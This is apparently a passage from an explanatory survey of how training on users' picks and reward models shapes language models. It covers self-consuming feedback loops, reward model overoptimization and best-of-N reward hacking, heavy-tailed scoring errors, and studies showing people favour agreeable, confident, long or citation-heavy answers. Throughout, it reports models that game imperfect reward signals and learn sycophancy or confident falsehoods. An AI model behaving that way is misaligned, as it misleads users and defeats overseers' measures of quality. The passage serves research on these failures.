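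Reference data also make the outcome less sensitive to small differences in users' taste. If the company trains only on users' picks, the share of flattering answers rises to 100% over a few hundred rounds when they win 51% of mixed pairs, and falls to zero when they win 49%. With 60% reference data, their share ends up within half a point of 30% in both cases.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that this contrast holds when raters are inconsistent and differ from one another. Training only on picks is unstable, meaning that a slight change in how much people like the answers can completely change the final result. If raters choose among N answers and the share of reference data is above 1 − 1/N (half for pairs, three quarters for sets of four), there is a single stable outcome, and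 the model approaches it from any starting point. A smaller share can also be enough. In the flattery example, 1% gives a single stable outcome, though not a very varied one.

### When users want different things

In these models, disagreement between users is noise around one average taste, but some users may want the opposite of what others want. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied two groups whose favorite answers are far apart. In every round, one group's taste decides the pick with probability q and the other's with probability 1 − q. The researchers proved that the model can keep both kinds of answer, even without reference data. The less each group likes the other's favorites, the closer the two kinds' final shares come to q and 1 − q. The researchers regard this mixture as a fair compromise because, in the clearest case,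 it matches a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics for dividing gains between parties.

However, the proof assumes that users choose from a very large number of candidates. Suppose 70% of users always pick the flattering answer and 30% always pick the plain one. With very many candidates, both groups nearly always find what they want, and the model settles at 70% flattering answers. With pairs, users have a choice only when the two answers differ, and they pick the flattering one in 70% of those cases. The share of flattering answers then grows every round until the plain answers are gone, even though 30% of users prefer them.

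With four candidates, as in Midjourney's grid, the plain answers survive but shrink to 12% of the output. When tastes are this strictly opposed, a minority's favorites last only if the minority makes up more than 1/N of users, where N is the number of candidates. No minority is more than half of users, so ChatGPT's two-answer screen is the least favorable format for minority tastes. This, too, holds only if the company retrains the model only on users' picks.

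### When users get used to the model

What the model shows people may also change their tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that writing with a biased AI assistant changes people's opinions on the topic, and that writing with a language model changes the tone and vocabulary of their texts. The cited studies make it plausible that users come to prefer the kind of answer they see most often, but they did not measure this in people comparing answers.

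Suppose users prefer whichever style they are used to, so they usually choose flattering answers over other answers only when more than half of the model's output is already flattering. With repeated training on these choices, a model that starts at 45% flattery will end up with none, and one that starts at 55% will end up giving only flattering answers. This could happen even if the two groups of users were identical at the start. Both groups would end up content with their models, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal that the outcome depended on an accidental difference in where the models started.

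Wei and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of kinds of answer. In their model, users prefer answers whose features are closer to their current taste, and after each round that taste moves partway toward the new model's average output. If the company trains only on the answers users pick, any kind of answer can end up as the only kind the model produces and the kind users want. A kind is certain to take over if it starts close enough to that state, with most of the output already of that kind and users already leaning toward it. They call this "winner lock-in".

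Reference data can prevent it. There is a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point, if

share of picks × (L₁ + 2 × L₂) < 1

L₁ limits how strongly the picked answers respond to a change in the model's output, and L₂ how strongly they respond to a change in taste. Both depend on s, the sharpness of the users' choices:

L₁ = 2e^(2s) × (2 + e^(2s)) and L₂ = 2s × e^(4s)

If s is 1, users pick the best possible match over the worst possible one 88% of the time. The condition then holds only if picks make up at most about 0.3% of the training data.

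Wei and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that this condition is far stricter than necessary. Their simulated users had a sharpness of 5, for which the condition allows fewer than one pick per ten billion training examples. Yet when picks made up 10% of the data, the ten classes stayed close to equal for all twenty rounds, whether the users initially preferred airplanes or cats. When the data was half picks and half reference data, airplanes settled at about 50%. With picks alone, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the users initially preferred them, and cats took over when the users preferred cats.

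These runs are better evidence about the effect of reference data than about the effect of changing tastes. The users' taste moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so their picks depended almost entirely on their original preference. When it moved 30% of the way, airplanes took over more slowly. The generator was still making all ten classes at first, so the users began to like all of them, and their picks favored airplanes less strongly until airplanes had become common.

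The runs also suggest that real training changes a model more slowly than the formulas predict. With choices this sharp and a very large set of candidates, an ideal model would go from 10% airplanes to about 94% in a single round, but the actual generator took many rounds. One likely reason is that the researchers kept half of the 10,000 pictures in each round, so they could not select very strictly. Another is that they trained only briefly on the pictures they kept. The round counts in the flattery example therefore describe an ideal learner, and a real company's model could take longer.

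Choosing the reference data carefully reduces how much of it is needed. Wei and colleagues wanted four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) to each stay above 8% of the output, although the users preferred airplanes. When half of the training data were ordinary photographs from all ten classes, the four fell to between 6% and 8%. When the researchers calculated which mix of classes would need the fewest photographs, a third was enough to keep all four above 8%. A company could do the same for a kind of answer that it values but users rarely pick, such as a polite correction, if it knows in advance which kinds it wants to protect.

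All of this assumes that people choose honestly and that each model learns only from its own users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that malicious users can steer a model away from what its other users want, and that adding real data does not always prevent this. If developers also train on the output of each other's models, even honest choices can move a model away from its users' preferences, according to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026).

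## When does picking the best-looking answer stop giving better answers?

Choosing the best-looking answer usually gives a better answer than choosing at random, even when the person choosing is easily impressed. It gives worse answers if the attractive ones tend to be bad, or if the selection is strong enough to find rare answers that the judge badly overrates. A company that trains a reward model on millions of picks can select that strongly, but one person choosing between two replies rarely does.

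### Quality and appeal

Suppose a user's impression of an answer is the sum of its quality q (how correct and useful it is) and its surface appeal a (which might come from a confident tone or tidy formatting). The user picks the answer with the highest q + a. Quality and appeal both follow bell curves centered on zero.

Under these assumptions, average quality changes in a straight line with the impression, so the winner's average quality is

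m × covariance(q, q + a) / spread(q + a)

Spread means standard deviation, and m is the winner's average lead over the mean, measured in standard deviations, which is 1.03 for four candidates. Since m and the spread are always positive, picking improves quality only if quality and impression are positively correlated, so that better answers tend to make a better impression.

Suppose an answer's impression on a user is the sum of its quality and its appeal, which are unrelated. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 2, impression has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The best-looking of four answers then makes an impression that is, on average, 1.03 × 2.24 = 2.30 above the mean. Quality accounts for a fifth of the variance, so it contributes a fifth of that lead, or 0.46, and appeal contributes the other 1.84.

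If appeal and quality have a correlation of −0.6, the more attractive answers are usually worse. The covariance between quality and impression becomes 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, and the winner's quality is 0.13 below average.

| Appeal of the four candidates | Winner's quality | Winner's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| the same for all | +1.03 | 0 |
| spread 2, unrelated to quality | +0.46 | +1.84 |
| spread 2, correlation −0.6 with quality | −0.13 | +1.79 |

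When appeal is unrelated to quality, the user gets less than half of the possible improvement but still does better than someone picking at random. The picks do harm only if appeal varies more than quality and its correlation with quality is below −1/spread(a), which is −0.5 here.

Such a strong negative correlation is unlikely across all requests but plausible for some. Someone who asks which antibiotic to take for a cold may prefer an answer that names one to an answer explaining that antibiotics don't work on colds. Suppose a tenth of requests have the correlation of −0.6, and in the rest appeal is unrelated to quality. Picking the best-looking answer then raises quality by 0.40 on average, and a company that tracks only the average will miss the harm in that tenth.

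In this model, adding candidates strengthens the effect of picking but never reverses it, because the number of candidates affects only m. However, the impression is a poorer guide to quality among the most impressive answers. When appeal is unrelated to quality, the correlation between impression and quality is 0.45 across all answers but only 0.15 within the most impressive 1%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the same kind of model and calls this pattern benign because the quality of the selected answers still keeps rising.

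### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Real reward models aren't always this reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system selects more and more strongly for a reward model's score. Doing this with people would have required a huge number of human judgments, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They called it the gold model.

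The researchers used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. A language model then wrote many answers to each request, and the researchers picked the one that a small reward model scored highest. Finally, they scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

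As the number of candidates grew, the small reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimization, and for best-of-N it followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The number α sets how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

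Suppose the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates. The chosen answers would be no better than ordinary ones at d = 4, which takes about 24 million candidates, so quality declines slowly after the peak as candidates are added. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

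More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Larger reward models also did better, because β fell steadily with their size. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were already better, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

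Training the language model by reinforcement learning gave a different curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement or the same harm. A KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore doesn't show what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal scores from the small reward model, and in that comparison reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

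Penalizing KL divergence did not raise the gold score that the model reached at any given divergence. It only made training stop earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The problem also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in answer quality for DPO and related methods.

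The gold model can also be wrong, just as people can. In the 2022 experiment, the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and "A sponge" was among its first ten answers. Out of 100 candidates, the small reward model scored an answer about a tornado highest, but the gold model scored that answer much lower. Out of 30,000, the small reward model scored an answer about a pothole highest, and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge.

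The experiment therefore measures how far a reward model departs from the judge whose choices trained it. People also sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment can't capture this problem. If the judge were a user who liked confident mistakes, a reward model that copied that judge perfectly would show no overoptimization in this kind of test.

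### Why the true score falls

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the general problem this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The saying is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using the four forms of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure is the true goal plus unrelated noise, such as an answer's quality plus appeal that has nothing to do with quality. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore selects partly for the noise. If both parts follow bell curves, selection still raises quality on average, only less efficiently, so this form can't explain a falling gold score.

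The researchers mainly blame the extremal form, in which selection reaches answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every pair a reward model learned from, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where more text helps, and the system will then pick answers that are far too long.

The causal form arises when a measure is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the adversarial form, the model manipulates the measure on purpose. The researchers thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

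### Rare but enormous errors

A few enormous scoring errors, even ones unrelated to quality, can make it harmful to choose from more candidates. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand contains an odd string of symbols that earns it the top score whatever its quality. With four candidates, such an answer rarely appears, and the winner's average quality is 1.03, the same as with a perfect judge. With 100 candidates, the average rises to 2.27. With 1,000, the odd answer appears in 63% of sets, and the average falls to 1.19. With 5,000, it falls to 0.02, and nearly all the benefit of selection is gone.

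A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed and answer quality is not, a very high score usually comes from one huge error, and the answer itself is about average. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, an answer with a very high score is usually good, though somewhat overrated.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, they give a rough rule. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal, one should not select a smaller share of the options than

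√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is keeping about 49% of answers, or roughly one out of two. Keeping one out of four requires a correlation of about 0.97, and keeping the top 1% requires 0.99995. If the errors are most extreme for the worst answers, selection can even lower quality without bound.

When scoring errors have heavy tails, training can also raise the average score by favoring overrated answers while incurring little KL penalty. Suppose one answer in a million is overrated by 1,000 points. If training makes the model give that answer 1% of the time, the average score rises by 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If one answer in a trillion is overrated by a million points, giving it once in 100,000 replies also adds 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.00015. If errors follow a bell curve, answers overrated by 1,000 standard deviations are so rare that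 giving them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and being no more useful than before. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting point keeps making the model better. The proof shows only that useless high-scoring models exist, so it is less clear whether real training would find them.

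The researchers also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary answers roughly followed a bell curve. A search found text with unusually high scores, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of quality, in which case light tails don't guarantee a good result.

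Best-of-N is less exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning, because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely. With four candidates, an answer that the model generates one time in a million is chosen at most four times in a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for moderately heavy tails, best-of-N avoids the severe failures that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty allows.

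### Newer results on best-of-N

One weakness of the 2022 experiment is that it used another reward model as its measure of truth. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. When they used a reward model to pick from more and more candidates, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high. They also proved that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can get worse once N passes a threshold, and proposed a more cautious selection rule that avoids the decline.

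*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, average quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates, N, grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer with a sample of reliable quality ratings can therefore look for the best N by increasing it until quality stops improving.

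The researchers compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one experiment, they made a reward model wrong only about its top-scoring answers. If the scores are wrong for only the top 5% of answers, a pair of candidates includes at least one such answer about 10% of the time, while a set of fifty includes one 92% of the time. A reward model can therefore be reliable for comparing two typical answers and still choose badly from a large set.

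Automatic tests of code can also pass faulty programs. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, and a test passes all of those and 10% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 programs, 10 correct and 9 faulty ones pass, so only 53% of the programs that pass are correct. If the model makes twenty attempts, at least one is correct 88% of the time, but a system that delivers one of the passing programs still delivers a correct one only about half the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this gap between how often a model produces a correct program and how often one is selected using a flawed test. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that the best number of attempts with imperfect tests is often small.

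Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge a method by its win rate, which is how often its answer is better than an ordinary one. They proved that if the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly, best-of-N with a suitable N is as good as any method by this standard, though too large an N can still do harm. They argue that win rate is the more natural standard because people mostly compare answers and never put a number on their quality.

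That argument is fair for poems or casual conversation, where it is hard to say what a quality of 2.3 would mean, but it is less convincing when mistakes have consequences. A win rate, like a pick, leaves out how much worse the losing answer was, so a method can have a high win rate and still occasionally do serious damage.

The right amount of selection may also vary by request. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found in theory that taking the top-scoring answer works well when high scores are rare, and that more caution is better when many answers score near the maximum. Its method estimates which situation applies to each request, and it improved results on math, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

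### From one user to a million picks

A user who chooses between two answers applies very little selection. The KL divergence is at most 0.19, far below the point where overoptimization normally shows up, and the chosen answer looks only 0.56 standard deviations better than average. Choosing the better-looking answer is likely to lower quality only if that answer is usually the worse one.

A reward model allows much stronger selection because it combines many people's picks and can score any number of new answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much. In their model, the improvement in true score can't exceed

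σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the compared answers that would suit a given request. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't support more selection than picking the best of those answers.

With a million comparisons and p = 1, the limit is 5.4 standard deviations if the KL divergence is large enough, or 3.9 if only one answer in a thousand suits the request. These limits are seven to ten times the gain from a single choice between two answers. Each additional comparison adds less, because the gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain possible with a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion.

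To test the square-root formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The requests came from users of Arena, a public site where people compare AI models. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. The formula without the square root fit the data almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by retraining a language model.

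In the quality-and-appeal model, stronger selection magnifies the changes in both quality and appeal. If appeal is unrelated to quality, one choice between two answers raises quality by 0.25 and appeal by 1.0. Selection at 5.4 standard deviations would raise quality by 2.4 and appeal by almost 10. If the correlation between them is −0.6, quality falls instead, and the loss grows from 0.07, too small to notice, to 0.67. These figures assume that the bell curves continue into extremely rare answers, where the reward model is least reliable, so the true result could be worse.

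A reward model also has an advantage over any single user, because individual quirks cancel out across many picks. Suppose half the variance of appeal comes from personal taste and the other half from something nearly everyone likes, such as a confident tone. One user's impression has a correlation of 0.45 with quality, while an ideal reward model trained on everyone's picks would have a correlation of 0.58. Collecting more picks does not remove the effect of the shared preference.

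A company can also keep collecting picks on the new model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, so going from four rounds to eight would add only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that fresh feedback slows overoptimization but helps less each time.

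New picks correct a mistake only if users notice it. If a reward model has started to favor absurdly long answers, users will reject them and the next reward model will learn to score them lower. If it favors confident answers that are wrong and users can't spot the errors, the next reward model will learn the same preference from their picks.

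## Which features of an answer win comparisons?

People tend to favor answers that agree with them, sound confident, are long and cite many sources. Each feature has a modest effect by itself. Where researchers have measured choices, an answer with clearly more of one feature usually wins 52 to 60 comparisons out of 100. People also favor correct answers, but less reliably when errors are hard to spot.

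These results come from studies in which people judged existing answers, so they describe preferences before any training. The preferences are harder to interpret than to measure because a longer answer, for example, may win by containing more useful detail or merely by looking thorough. A study can separate these two explanations only if it also measures quality without relying on the same judges.

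### Agreement

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or in their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether it comes from people's choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid raters had picked the more helpful reply. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's views, and then estimated how much each feature added to an answer's chance of being picked.

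No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and being truthful also made an answer more likely to win. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices between new pairs of answers, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

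Small effects like these can add up. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.24 points raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If being correct is worth 0.24 points, and a wrong answer has three attractive features worth 0.24 each, the wrong answer leads by 0.48 and wins 62% of the time. The analysis may have missed some errors, because GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, and a convincing mistake could fool both GPT-4 and the rater.

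Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority judgment of human graders in 92% of 299 test cases.

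The researchers, who work at Meta, applied this method to three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes by users of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's win rate, leaving out equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
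| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% is close to the 60% in the earlier flattery example, where repeatedly training only on the picked answers made most answers flattering. But much of the agreement in these datasets was deserved. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A judge who cares about accuracy should prefer agreement in those cases.

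Invalid claims about moral or personal matters are more revealing. For these, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so judges in those last two datasets showed little or no preference for undeserved validation. The margin in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

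Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people generally prefer agreement. That conclusion fits the other two datasets better than Chatbot Arena, whose votes most resemble users' choices in a live product. The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, though, because it could come from just over 100 comparisons, the researchers' cutoff for reporting a category. They also warn that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may wrongly learn that agreement itself is good.

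### Agreement in personal advice

Relationship advice rarely has a provably correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues used the verdict of a crowd in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They chose Reddit posts about disputes in which the forum's community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. In one experiment, 804 participants each read one of these disputes and one AI reply, which sided with either the writer or the community. Participants rated the quality of the replies that sided with the writer 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 9%.

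In another experiment, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm what users had done and another not to. Participants rated the affirming version 0.46 points higher, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it.

Nobody in these experiments chose between two replies. Judging by the margin of error in the chat experiment, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, when one random user of the affirming chatbot is paired with one random user of the other chatbot, the first would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time. That figure might change if users saw both replies together, because the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and users could notice the omission if the second reply mentioned that person.

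After the chat, people who had used the affirming version considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Whether that is bad depends on the conflict. Some of the affirmation may have been fair, since the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and no outsider judged who was at fault. The first experiment is better evidence that people rate undeserved support highly, because it had crowd verdicts. The team later published the work in *Science*, with more than 2,400 participants according to Stanford (2026). Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that participants preferred the sycophantic models even when they gave bad advice.

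In a 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart compared chatbots that agree with users and chatbots that actively disagree. As Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), each of 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default settings.

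People who got the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more interested in using it again. Those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that eleven leading models affirmed the user in 51% of disputes where the Reddit community had blamed the user.

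Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and notes that the experiment covered a single conversation and didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more only because they are defending themselves. Still, people enjoyed one chatbot most and felt they learned most from another. A company that recorded only enjoyment or return visits would favor validation.

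PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment that separated a chatbot's validation of the user from its one-sided choice of facts. Users' enjoyment came mainly from the validation, while the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. If this holds more widely, a chatbot could keep a warm tone and present both sides of an issue without losing much of its appeal.

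### Confidence

A confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Paid raters looked for factual errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Paid raters flagged factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
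|---|---|---|
| cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters marked errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate the researchers did, but in authoritative answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The raters had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, which a ChatGPT user glancing at two replies doesn't have.

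The researchers' own figures rest on about 60 answers per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers, so it isn't good evidence that an authoritative style causes more errors. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The gap between the raters' and the researchers' figures is much larger, and it widens steadily as answers become more assertive.

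Overall quality scores, which other raters gave from 1 to 5, correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. Confidence may impress people, or good answers may tend to sound confident. The hidden instructions help separate these explanations, and authoritative answers did score slightly higher than ordinary ones. The low scores of cautious answers are less informative because many of those answers really were less useful. The models were instructed to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%.

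In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters to give overall scores and another to look for specific errors. Refusals lowered the overall scores most. Factual errors lowered them much less, even when the second group had noticed the errors. Raters can therefore undervalue accuracy in two ways, by missing factual errors or by giving them little weight.

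Raters also had trouble judging accuracy separately from their general impression. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked these answers down for factual errors too, although being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's facts less true. They apparently expected mistakes after a poor first impression, and people may also overlook mistakes when an answer impresses them.

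A conversational manner can have a similar effect to a confident one. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The study measured trust in a chatbot, not choices between two chatbots.

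### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers up to the point where the answers became repetitive. Users' votes show a similar preference. In spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley ran a section of Chatbot Arena for models that can search the web. Users typed their own requests, saw replies from two anonymous models and voted. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 12,652 of these votes by adding features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula.

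Users tended to prefer longer answers. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one that was longer by one unit on a rescaled measure of length would have a 58% chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.334). For requests to look up a fact, the chance would be 54% (a coefficient of 0.156). Users thus cared less about length where a short answer would do, which suggests that they partly want the detail and aren't just impressed by bulk. It's unclear from the study how much of the preference is justified, because nobody lengthened an answer while keeping its useful content the same.

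The evidence on formatting is thinner. Miroyan and colleagues also compared a Gemini model with and without web search on the ordinary part of the site. When users asked for help editing or processing text, they more often chose the version without search, which often used headings and lists. But a difference of this size would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the two versions differed in more than layout.

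### Apparent evidence

Citations can make an answer easier to check, but they can also make it look reliable to people who never check. In the Search Arena votes, answers with more citations were more likely to win. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning for an answer that is one unit higher on this measure.

To check whether the citations supported the claims, the researchers had a language model break about 800 conversations into separate claims and compare each one with the page it cited. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Either coefficient corresponds to a 57% chance of winning, so users rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

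Many irrelevant citations linked to pages that were on a related topic or that said something slightly different from the claim, so a user would have to open the link and read carefully to notice. It is less certain that the citations themselves won the votes. An answer with more citations, relevant or not, may also make more claims, and some users may have wanted the extra information. An experiment could settle this by adding irrelevant links to some copies of an answer without changing the text.

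Users did respond to the kind of source. Answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow did slightly better (0.073), and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). When the researchers read the losing answers, they found sensible reasons for the Wikipedia result. Wikipedia articles are often too broad for a specific question, and they are a weak source for things like last night's sports results.

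### How often the correct answer wins

The most direct test is to have people choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and grouped them into eight levels of difficulty. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was among the easiest and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" among the hardest. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed convincingly. Five paid raters judged each pair without internet access.

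The raters tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed the same pattern, and for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the correct answer stated that the user was wrong without explaining why, the reward model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time. A true answer may therefore need the same attractive detail as a false one to win.

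The test was harder than an ordinary comparison because its false answers were more persuasive than those a user would usually see. The researchers generated 4,096 attempts at each one and kept the attempt that another reward model scored highest. But the test was also easier in one way, because the raters did not hold the misconception themselves. A user who believes the false claim has more reason to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

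The researchers called a misconception hard if Claude 2 rated it as likely to be true, which partly explains why the reward model behind Claude 2 did worse on the hard ones. It doesn't explain why the human raters did worse on them too. But some of the supposed misconceptions are debatable, such as the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss, and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

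*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also tested whether choosing from more answers would help avoid sycophancy. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers about each misconception, and a judge picked one. For the hardest misconceptions, even a perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, so in roughly half of these cases it passed over an available truthful one.

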